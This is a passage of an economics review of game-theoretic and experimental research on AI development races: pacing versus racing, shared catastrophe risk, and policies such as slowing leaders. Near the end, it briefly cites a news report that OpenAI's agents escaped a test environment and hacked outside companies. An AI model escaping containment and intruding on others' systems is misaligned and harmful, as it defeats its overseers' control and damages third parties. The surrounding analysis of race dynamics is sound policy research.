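| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 0.345 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 0.345 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.335 | 0.345 | No chance is high enough |

A leader with a small lead risks little by slowing down, so it doesn't need much confidence in its rival. The larger the lead, the longer it must wait for the benefits of joint pacing while the follower reduces its profits.

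### Are the firms' speeds complements?

Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse their equilibria in terms of strategic complementarity, so what follows is an interpretation of their results.

Both firms rank the two equilibria in the same order, so these look like the largest and smallest equilibria of a supermodular game in which firms choose how much restraint to show. The complementarity comes from the risk, which falls only if both firms slow down when they are tied. In current profits, capabilities are substitutes. A unit of progress raises a firm's profit by the same proportion whatever its rival's capability, so it adds less profit when the rival is strong and the firm's profit is already smaller.

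The resemblance is weaker when one firm is ahead. In the pacing profile, when the leader slows down, the follower races until the firms are level. Catching up makes joint pacing possible, but anyone who compared the firms' speeds during this period might conclude that restraint by one firm does nothing to restrain the other.

The leader's reaction also runs against complementarity. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that the leader's speed in the pacing profile never falls as its lead grows. In the worked case, a leader on the safety threshold slows down if its lead is less than about 0.29 and races forever if its lead is greater. With a lead of 0.28, the leader would slow down and there would be no risk of disaster. If a temporary rule held the follower back so that the lead was 0.30 instead, the leader would race, and because the hazard keeps rising, a disaster would certainly happen eventually.

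This is intertemporal substitutability, since the leader will race faster tomorrow if the follower is weaker today. Fudenberg and Koh similarly explain that the follower races because slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait for it. In Harris and Vickers's race for a prize, a leader tries harder as its rival closes in, whereas in the AI race a rival that draws level also becomes a partner in avoiding disaster.

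At the safety threshold, once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, the leader slows down regardless of the size of its lead. Above the threshold, the firms' behaviour also depends on how far safety has fallen behind. In the worked case, firms that are level pause if the frontier is up to about 0.65 above safety. Beyond that, they prefer to race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean more than 1.3 units of time at high risk. The same two firms may therefore pause or race depending only on their past behaviour.

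### What history-dependent strategies add

Firms that can react to the whole history of play, not just the current state, can punish a rival for racing even after the rival has returned to a safe level.

Proposition 3 of Fudenberg and Koh uses the simplest punishment, in which both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, then race forever. The threat is credible if the hazard can never exceed (1 − g)α, where α is now the smallest proportional increase in profit from a unit of a firm's own progress. Under this condition, permanent pacing is an equilibrium outcome exactly when both firms prefer it to racing at every point along the path. The result holds for many profit functions. For the exponential profits used above, the requirement is the same as in Theorem 1, so history-based punishments do not make pacing possible at any lower risk.

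They do make other forms of cooperation possible. In Proposition 2, the firms take turns, with one racing while the other waits, and any departure again leads to permanent racing. Both firms can earn more this way than by pacing if the hazard above safety is a constant λ between the two cutoffs and r + λ is less than α. With α = 2, β = 1.5, r = 0.8, g = 1/2 and λ = 0.3, pacing is worth 1.82 to each firm, while taking turns can be worth more than 3.33.

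Taking turns benefits each firm because a long lead is so profitable that the gains during its own turn outweigh both the risk and its losses while it waits. At each moment one firm goes faster than the safe pace and the other goes slower, which looks more like a game of substitutes. The arrangement also exposes everyone to a danger that keeping to the safe pace would avoid. Real companies seem unlikely to use it, since no turn in the construction is shorter than the one before, and the firm whose turn it is must trust the other to stand still until the turn ends. It is also impossible in the worked case, where r alone exceeds α.

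Theorem 2 covers all subgame-perfect equilibria, however complicated the strategies. Its first part shows that below the lower cutoff, firms that start level on the safety threshold always race if r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). This extra condition makes firms too impatient to benefit from taking turns. It is demanding, since with α = 2 and β = 1 the right-hand side is 5, and with g = 1/2 the discount rate would have to be above 4.5 rather than 3.

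The second part gives an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any date, assuming that r exceeds α and g exceeds 1/2. If a firm pauses, its rival can pull ahead, but the rival would also lose everything in a disaster and so has a reason to wait for safety. The rival's caution guarantees the paused firm a minimum payoff. Fudenberg and Koh apply the argument repeatedly to raise this minimum, then rule out any equilibrium in which the risk of disaster is too high for both firms to receive it.

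The resulting limit can be very loose. With the parameters of the paper's phase diagram (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.9 and a hazard of 4.8D), it is no lower than the risk from racing at full speed throughout. The guarantee is then at most 0.476, and the theorem's generous estimate of the average profit of two firms that run the full risk is higher, at about 0.51.

### When stopping is final

Whether firms can restart after stopping matters in an AI race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at the same fixed speed and choose only when to stop permanently. Only advancing the frontier creates risk, so the risk ends once both have stopped, however advanced their technology is. Each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

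In one of their examples, each firm earns its market share, which depends on its lead, times a prize that grows with its own technology. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at rate 0.4, the prize grows at rate 0.3, and the sensitivity of market share to the lead is 1. If one firm stops at date 1, the other's best reply is to stop at about 2.33. If the first stops at date 2, the other's best reply is to stop at about 2.79. Stopping dates are complements for the second firm, but when the first stops one unit earlier, the second stops less than half a unit earlier.

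The firms therefore have little reason to stop early. When one has to stop first, it waits until about time 3.47 in this example, and the other stops at the same moment. By then, a firm would no longer want to continue alone, even if its rival's technology stayed at the same level. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium takes the frontier beyond this date. They assume that each firm's proportional gain from advancing never falls as its rival advances, but warn that the equilibria need not form a lattice, although they would in a supermodular game.

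Before that date, the two firms cannot stop together. Each would do better to continue after the other stops, because a firm that has stopped cannot respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that has slowed down can speed up again, so the firms can both keep holding back at hazards where a lone leader would keep racing.

### When the first deployment ends the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion: the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy a dangerous technology. Two players compete for a prize V, which only the first to deploy can win. Deploying costs I and is safe with probability π. If it goes wrong, both players lose C. (In a more general version, the follower gets a share of the prize.) The payoffs are

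leader: πV − (1 − π)C − I

follower: −(1 − π)C.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)C)/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". With I = 1, π = 0.8 and C = 100, it runs from 1.25 to 26.25. If C rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 251.25 and the lower one does not change.

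The comparison assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy. Suppose V is 10, a player earns nothing if neither deploys, and each is equally likely to be first if both try. One player's payoffs are then:

| | The rival holds back | The rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −13 | −16.5 |
| Hold back | 0 | −20 |

Deploying is worth 3.5 more than holding back if the rival deploys, and 13 less if the rival holds back. The decisions are therefore strong complements at this point, with two equilibria, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region. The loss from a catastrophe, C, cancels out only when the rival deploys (the right-hand column). Raising C to 1,000 would leave the gain of 3.5 unchanged but increase the loss against a rival that holds back from 13 to 193.

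Tan defends the assumption by treating the rival's acceleration as the default in a race already under way. In a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon instead let players choose whether to race at all, and find that mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

A better argument for Tan's view is that if the prize will one day be large enough, or the technology safe enough, to make deployment worthwhile, each player will want to act just before the other. Players who reason backwards from that point may abandon restraint today. But Tan doesn't solve the game this way. Although the model includes a prize that changes randomly and safety that improves with time, Tan derives its thresholds by comparing the two payoffs at a single moment.

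A player can have more reason to race if it trusts its own system more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, and a catastrophe means a loss of 100, going first lowers its expected loss from 30 to 20. Tan therefore expects that a limited accident would not slow the race, and might speed it up, unless it led to new rules. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, evidence of greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that races ahead wins no final prize and its rival can still respond.

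### When waiting teaches states how to be safe

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper, models races between states in which waiting has a direct benefit. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance per period of moving up a level. It can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait. Deployment may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing. At the third level, deployment always works and is perfectly safe.

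Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster and −e if it loses the race, where e measures the enmity between the states. Suppose both states are at the second level and will wait for the safe version if the race doesn't end this period. Each then expects to lose half the time, for an expected payoff of −e/2. If its rival waits, a state gains from deploying the weaker version now only if e times the chance that the attempt ends the race, by victory or disaster, is more than twice the chance of disaster.

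If an attempt has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and e is 0.3, deploying lowers a state's expected payoff by 0.025 when its rival waits but raises it by 0.0175 when its rival deploys. Deploying helps in the second case because the rival's attempt may cause a disaster or win the race, and a state that also deploys has a chance to win first. Stafford and colleagues find computationally that, over a middle range of incentives, each state holds back if and only if it expects the other to do the same.

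Stafford and colleagues' main results concern the equilibrium with the lowest risk of disaster, and one is that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In an example with low enmity, one state starts at the second level and the other at the first. If the most powerful version a state can build has a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed, neither state deploys it at these levels. If the chance falls to 15 per cent, both deploy it at once, and the calculated risk that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to 16 per cent. They point out that complementarity makes the problem worse, because when one state takes more risk, the other comes under pressure to do the same.

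### Which assumptions matter

In all four models, a shared danger can give rivals a common interest in restraint, but the models differ in whether that interest can change anyone's behaviour.

| Model | Whose technology creates the risk | Can a player that holds back respond later? | What greater danger does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The leader's, while it is above the safety threshold | Yes, by speeding up | Favours pacing over racing |
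| *Racing to Ruin* | The leader's, while it is still advancing | No, stopping is final | Lowers the limits on how far the frontier can go |
| Tan | That of the first player to deploy | No, deployment ends the race | Nothing, if each expects the other to deploy |
| Stafford and colleagues | That of any state that deploys before the third level | Only if the other's attempt achieves nothing | Can make states avoid the riskiest version |

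The source of the risk also determines whether a large gap between competitors is dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a follower cannot cause a disaster while it is behind, but a large gap is dangerous because the leader stops waiting for the follower. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard can cause a disaster itself, and is more likely to do so because it understands the technology less well. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning, it cuts corners, and the risk falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, it waits, and the risk rises when it draws level. Helping a laggard catch up could therefore make the race safer in either model, but only in Stafford and colleagues' model could it also make the race more dangerous.

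## Measured reactions to a rival

People who play a simplified AI race for money tend to choose risky development more often after their rival has. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found this pattern in 2,888 choices by 338 online participants. The data give much weaker support to the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes players take more risks.

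### The experimental race

Each participant runs a company that competes with one other. In every round, both choose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then see each other's choice. Safe development adds 1.0 to a company's progress and unsafe development adds 1.5. After the fifth round, and after each later one, the race ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company with more progress wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies share the prize. Companies also earn a little in each round:

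| | The rival is safe | The rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Within a round, unsafe development earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does. It is therefore the dominant choice, and speeds are neither complements nor substitutes in the round's payoff. All restraint, and any financial reason to react to the rival, must come from later consequences, namely the prize and the risk of a setback.

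Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which makes it lose everything it has earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company was unsafe, multiplied by the treatment's maximum probability (10, 60 or 90 per cent).

These consequences make speeds complements over the race as a whole. Fernández Domingos and Han's expected payoffs imply the following gains, in units, from always being unsafe instead of always being safe:

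| Maximum risk | Gain if the rival is always safe | Gain if the rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +50.4 | +55.8 |
| 60% | −10.4 | +21.8 |
| 90% | −46.8 | +1.4 |

Going unsafe is always worth more against an unsafe rival than against a safe one, and the difference grows with the maximum risk, because an outright winner loses more from a setback than a company that shares the prize. When the maximum risk is 60 per cent, a company limited to these two plans does best to match its rival. Once companies can use more flexible plans, however, always being safe is no longer an equilibrium, because a rival can be unsafe just once, win by half a step and run little risk.

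### Copying the rival's last move

Participants acted unsafely about 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and about 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. The results on rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses they ran afterwards.

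In the simplest regression that includes the history of the race, a rival's unsafe move multiplies the odds that the participant is unsafe in the next round by about 2.4, holding race position and the participant's own last move fixed. If the chance was 50 per cent after a safe move by the rival, it would be 70 per cent after an unsafe one. A fuller version lets the effect depend on the participant's own last move. For players who are level, the same 50 per cent would rise to 65 per cent if that move was safe and to 73 per cent if it was unsafe.

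The regressions do not identify the slope of a reaction, although this pattern looks like intertemporal complementarity. A participant who likes taking risks may provoke the rival early on and then continue as planned. The rival's last move would then predict the participant's next one even though the participant was not reacting to it. Another regression gives each pair its own baseline, which removes some of this bias. In that version, 50 per cent rises only to 57 per cent after the participant's own safe move, and the effect is not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.057). This estimate may be too low, since two players who copy each other's unsafe moves also look like a pair with an unusually high baseline.

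The first two rounds allow a cleaner test than the published regressions, which pool all rounds from the second onwards. Participants make their first choice before they know anything about their randomly assigned rival, so an estimate of how the rival's first move affects a participant's second would be causal.

Even if the reaction is real, it may not be the kind that the theorems on Markov equilibria describe. Under the rules, the rest of the race depends only on the round number and on how many times each company has been unsafe, so a player with a Markov strategy who knew these totals would ignore the rival's last move. The regressions control for the gap between the companies but not for each total, so the estimated effect of the last move may partly reflect the rival's total. The rest of the effect probably reflects retaliation or a guess about what the rival will do next.

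### Being ahead or behind

The estimated effect of race position is smaller and changes sign. The table shows how a lead of one full step changes the chance of an unsafe choice, depending on what happened in the last round. The figures come from the full regression, which also controls for the participant's first move, and assume a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice when the companies are level.

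| Last round | Change in log-odds per step ahead | Chance of being unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both were safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the rival was unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Only the participant was unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both were unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Being ahead is associated with more caution only among participants who have just acted safely. Even the estimate for mutual safety is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the first move (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression with a single effect of being ahead for all situations, leaders are, if anything, slightly more likely to act unsafely.

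One reason is that unsafe moves put companies ahead, so the leaders include many people who take risks whatever their position. This biases the estimates against finding that leaders are careful, and the true effect of falling behind could be larger than the estimates in the table. Because the experiment did not assign positions at random, the data cannot show whether it is.

The rules do give a laggard a reason to take risks. Suppose the maximum risk is 60 per cent and the players have reached the ninth and final round, in which one company has already been unsafe four times and the other twice. The leader will win whatever happens, and another unsafe move would cut its expected earnings by about 6.6 units. The laggard can't win and so can't suffer a setback, which means that an unsafe move earns it 1.4 units at no risk. (Real participants did not know which round would be the last.)

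That exemption limits how well the experiment's results apply to AI development, where a laggard that cuts corners may itself cause a disaster. The theories of discouragement also assume that effort is costly, whereas in the experiment the faster option costs less. One company's setback cannot harm the other, so the experiment lacks the shared danger that makes restraint possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Participants also see exactly how safe their rival has been, which a real developer would find hard to learn.

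### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models played the same race. Each model played against copies of itself and produced 60 individual records. To see what best predicted unsafe choices, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each population's decisions, using five predictors: the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap in progress, the maximum risk and the round number. The last two columns show the weights of two of these predictors.

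| Player | Unsafe in the first five rounds | Weight of rival's last move | Weight of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

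GPT-5.4-nano acts unsafely almost exactly as often as people do, but its rival's last move is a weak predictor of what it will do next. The rival's last move predicts Claude Sonnet 5's behavior about as well as it predicts people's, but Claude Sonnet 5 acts unsafely less than half as often as people do. Matching people's average rate of unsafe behavior is therefore weak evidence that a model would respond to a rival as a person would.

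The weights measure how useful each variable is for prediction. They have no sign, so they don't show whether a model matches its rival's moves or does the opposite. They can also mislead, because a rival's last move can predict a model's choice without influencing it. Claude Opus 5, for example, is unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk is 10 per cent and in almost none when it is 90 per cent. Its rival is a copy that does the same, so the rival's last move mostly indicates which treatment they are in. Playing the models against scripted rivals that move at random would remove this problem.

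People also vary far more than any one model does. Pham and colleagues grouped the records of play into eleven common patterns. People's records covered all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 record fell into one of two. Instructions can override a model's usual behaviour. Changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk barely correlated with unsafe play.

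Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rises or falls steadily as companies are added, and a steady trend would be hard to interpret because adding companies also changes the payoffs. Each round's revenue of 4 is divided in proportion to speed, and safe companies pay a cost of 1, so when all five companies in a race are safe, each loses 0.2 a round.

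In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when in sole last place. With a risk-seeking executive, the order reversed: it was unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading or tied, and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the same mechanical effect as in the human data, since a model that is often unsafe will often be in front.

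It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. This shows that a model can recall the rules and still get the state of the race wrong. It does not show that the seven models in the table made the same mistakes, because Qwen was not one of them. These results are relevant to decisions that a developer might delegate to a language model, and much less to how rival companies' managers respond to each other.

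### Memory-chip makers

Studies of real firms involve higher stakes but give researchers less control. In *Essays in Empirical Industrial Economics*, Zulehner (2001) studied makers of DRAM, a type of computer memory, using quarterly data on each firm's shipments from 1974 to 1996. These firms' costs fell as they gained experience, and their rivals also benefited from some of that experience. Zulehner asked whether the firms committed to a production plan or considered how their output would affect their rivals' later output.

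The key number, θ, is the change in a rival's output next quarter when a firm produces one more chip now. If θ is negative, outputs are intertemporal substitutes.

| Chip generation | Estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | −0.65 | 0.15 |
| 256K | −3.85 | 0.90 |
| 1MB | −4.97 | 0.70 |

All three estimates are significantly negative. Leakage was significant for the two older generations but apparently too small to turn substitutes into complements, although leakage can do this in the theory of learning by doing.

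Zulehner's method aims to measure a reaction indirectly, through prices. A firm that expects extra output today to discourage its rivals tomorrow will produce more than its costs and current market share would otherwise justify, and so accept a lower price. The method estimates θ from how much lower the price is. This estimate is the slope of a reaction only if the rest of the model is right, including the cost function and the assumption that all firms react in the same way. Anything else that pushed prices down in the same pattern would also make the estimate more negative.

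The method also needs variables that are related to firms' output but not to unexplained changes in price. Zulehner's variables included the number of firms and average market shares, and both could easily respond to such changes. The sign of the estimates is more believable than their size, because the estimates for the two later generations, taken literally, mean that one extra chip would lead rivals to cut the next quarter's output by several chips.

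In the published article, *Testing Dynamic Oligopolistic Interaction* (2003), Zulehner extended the work to five generations and again found that firms behaved strategically over time. Ignoring this behaviour probably leads to overestimates of their profit margins. Zulehner's model simplifies one that Jarmin applied to American rayon makers in *Learning by Doing and Competition in the Early Rayon Industry* (1994). Jarmin found that the two leading firms took their rivals' reactions into account, which is evidence against fixed plans but does not by itself establish whether outputs were strategic complements or substitutes.

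Estimates like these assume that firms are in a particular kind of equilibrium, but colluding firms may not be in one. In *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, Salz and Vespa tested a related method in the laboratory by comparing its predictions with what players did under new rules. The errors due to collusion were mostly modest. Their game was about entering and leaving a market, so this is only weak evidence that collusion causes modest errors in estimates of how firms choose output.

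*The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* describes a later episode in the same industry that looked quite different from orderly substitution. DRAM makers raced to expand capacity before prices crashed in 2008. They preferred not to cut output even as prices plunged, so financially weaker firms left the market sooner. Each firm may have been responding to its rivals' expansion, or all of them may have been responding to the same earlier chip shortage. Because there is no way to separate these explanations, the episode shows only that the firms' investments rose together.

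Studies of innovation, by contrast, look at firms' positions but don't measure their reactions to rivals. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* cites work by Khanna, by Lerner, and by Czarnitzki and Kraft in which firms that are behind try to catch up. But a firm can try to catch up without reacting to the leader, as in Doraszelski's model.

Chip production resembles AI development in its expensive plants, short product generations and costs that fall with experience. But θ measures substitutability in how much of a standard product firms make, not in how fast they do research.

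## Safety policies in one-shot models and in long races

Many formal arguments about AI safety policy come from one-shot models. Long races can strengthen, weaken or reverse these arguments, depending on the policy.

### Three one-shot models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of this kind. Each of n teams picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capabilities are random and uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, capability matters more than skimping on safety in determining who wins. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's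 capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

Safety levels are complements in this equilibrium. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one cut its safety to 0.4, the other's best reply would fall to about 0.47. Armstrong and colleagues call the resulting decline a ratchet effect. They predict that the danger grows with enmity and, in most situations, with the number of teams. In this example, adding a third team would reduce everyone's safety from 0.5 to 0.33.

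In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the Tullock contests described earlier. Under their payoff formula, equal developers' performance levels are complements if better performance makes safety harder to achieve and spending on safety is fixed. This is because a developer loses less by adding risk to a race that a fast rival has already made risky. Once one developer is ahead, the two developers' responses to each other can have different signs, as they did in the race to two wins.

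The effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on three elasticities. Safety rises by α per cent when spending on safety rises by 1 per cent, performance rises by β per cent when spending on performance rises by 1 per cent, and safety falls by θ per cent when performance rises by 1 per cent. Between identical developers, a higher price for computing power makes the outcome safer exactly when θ exceeds α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 0.71 when θ is 2, but by 1.19 when θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete, whereas a small subsidy can increase the risk. They checked these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

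In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk of disaster. A University of Chicago account of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026) describes the firms' choices as complements, meaning that if one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk changes sign at a critical market size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good.

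### The proposals of 2026 and a calibrated race

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary, so the letter did not propose a speed limit.

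Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in a September essay. Six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on the speed of development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

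*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much such measures could achieve. In its model, three laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share throughout, so the game is strategically one-shot despite its long timeline.

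A racing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added up over the whole period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. The sensitivity κ measures how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In the calibration, this threshold is 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory, a reduction of only r, or 0.0025, would justify the delay. The racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the laboratories as a group, they take 69 months and run a 6 per cent risk.

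These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that the laboratories choose to spend half their computing power on research. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent.

Research shares in this model are not always complements. Near a symmetric equilibrium, a laboratory slows in response to a rival's slowdown only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses. This always holds for two laboratories, but the threshold is 3 for three and 8 for four. A rival's slowdown improves a laboratory's odds of winning, which gives it more to lose in a catastrophe. But if those odds were low, the improvement also makes extra research more effective, and with many laboratories this second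 effect is usually stronger. The calibrated race is exactly on the boundary, with three laboratories and a prize worth 3 times what each keeps regardless.

### Faster safety research

One-shot models usually predict that better safety research lowers the risk, but that developers offset part of the gain by going faster. In Gan's calibration, the offset depends on how much the laboratories already learn from each month of safety research:

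| Safety learning per month, relative to baseline | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 95% | 44% |

When safety research learns faster, a month of delay removes more of the remaining danger, but there is also less danger left to remove. The first effect is stronger when the learning rate is below its baseline, so faster learning slows the race there. Above the baseline, faster learning speeds up the race, though the risk still falls.

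Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 1 gives a more favourable result for a long race. When the safety threshold advances at speed g, pacing is an equilibrium if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is one if it is at most (1 − g)α, where α and β now measure how much a firm's profit depends on its own and its rival's capability. A higher g lowers both cutoffs because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. It may also lower the effective hazard, since racing firms get ahead of safety more slowly. But the proposition shows that the fall in the hazard never outweighs the fall in the cutoffs if the hazard rises no faster than in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

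With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.4 above the threshold, only racing is an equilibrium when g is 0.5, both racing and pacing are at 0.7, and only pacing is at 0.9. But fast safety research may not be enough to make pacing an equilibrium. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above safety, with a slope below 2 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is not an equilibrium at any g below 1.

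Proposition 1 also implies that a higher hazard favours pacing, so some kinds of safety research could encourage racing. Better containment, for example, might make models above the threshold less dangerous without helping the threshold advance. Suppose it cuts a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.4 when g is 0.5. Pacing is then no longer possible, and firms that had kept to a safe pace may start to race. The long-run risk of disaster could rise from zero to near certainty, even though every model has become safer. Stafford and colleagues found a similar reversal when making a technology safer gave states an incentive to deploy it early.

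Danger may have made at least one developer more willing to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that this had forced the company to pause training, and later said that developers might have to pace their progress. One company's reaction is not enough to show that its rivals would also slow down.

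The third part of Proposition 1 concerns patience. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard rises with distance, and patient firms care more about the higher hazards late in a race. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 therefore raises the effective hazard from 0.90 to 1.12. That is above the upper cutoff of 1, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Pressure to show investors quick results would lower the effective hazard. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, patience makes no difference.

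### Slowing only the leader

One-shot models give conflicting results on this policy. In Lee and Wilde's race, and in the account by UChicago Harris, slowing one firm reduces the pressure on the others. But Armstrong and colleagues find that if every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to full safety. With e = 1, a rule that halved a lead of 0.4 would cut the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2. Jensen and colleagues likewise find that when performance makes safety much harder, subsidising the more productive developer is better than subsidising its rival, because a wider gap lets the leader spend more on safety.

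Gan calculates what happens when one of three level laboratories cuts its research share and the other two respond:

| Restrained laboratory's share | Rivals' share | Risk if one laboratory is restrained | Risk if all three are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals do slow down from 50 per cent, but their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points by which the risk falls in the first row. Each laboratory carries a third of the hazard in this model, and the risk would still have fallen from 75 to about 61 per cent if the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent.

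In a long race, the response can go the other way. A leader's slowdown can encourage a discouraged laggard, as in the race to two wins. Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs imply a further problem if the restriction is permanent. Suppose two firms are level on the safety threshold and a rule forever holds firm 1 to the safe speed g. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, firm 2's payoffs per unit of current profit are

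keeping pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r − α + βg + λ).

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and λ = 0.8, firm 2 gets 0.400 from keeping to the safe pace and 0.435 from racing, so it races. Without the rule, firm 1 could answer by racing too. Firm 2 would then get only 0.357 from racing, so both firms could keep to the safe pace. The rule makes the race more dangerous because it prevents firm 1 from responding. With the rule in place, firm 2 would hold back only if λ were at least (1 − g)α, the upper cutoff.

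A temporary rule can help if it shortens the lead without permanently restricting the leader, because a shorter lead makes the leader more willing to wait.

### A fixed wait before a stronger model helps build the next

One-shot models have no waiting periods. The nearest equivalent is a limit or cost that applies to every developer. In Lee and Wilde's race, such a cost slows every firm.

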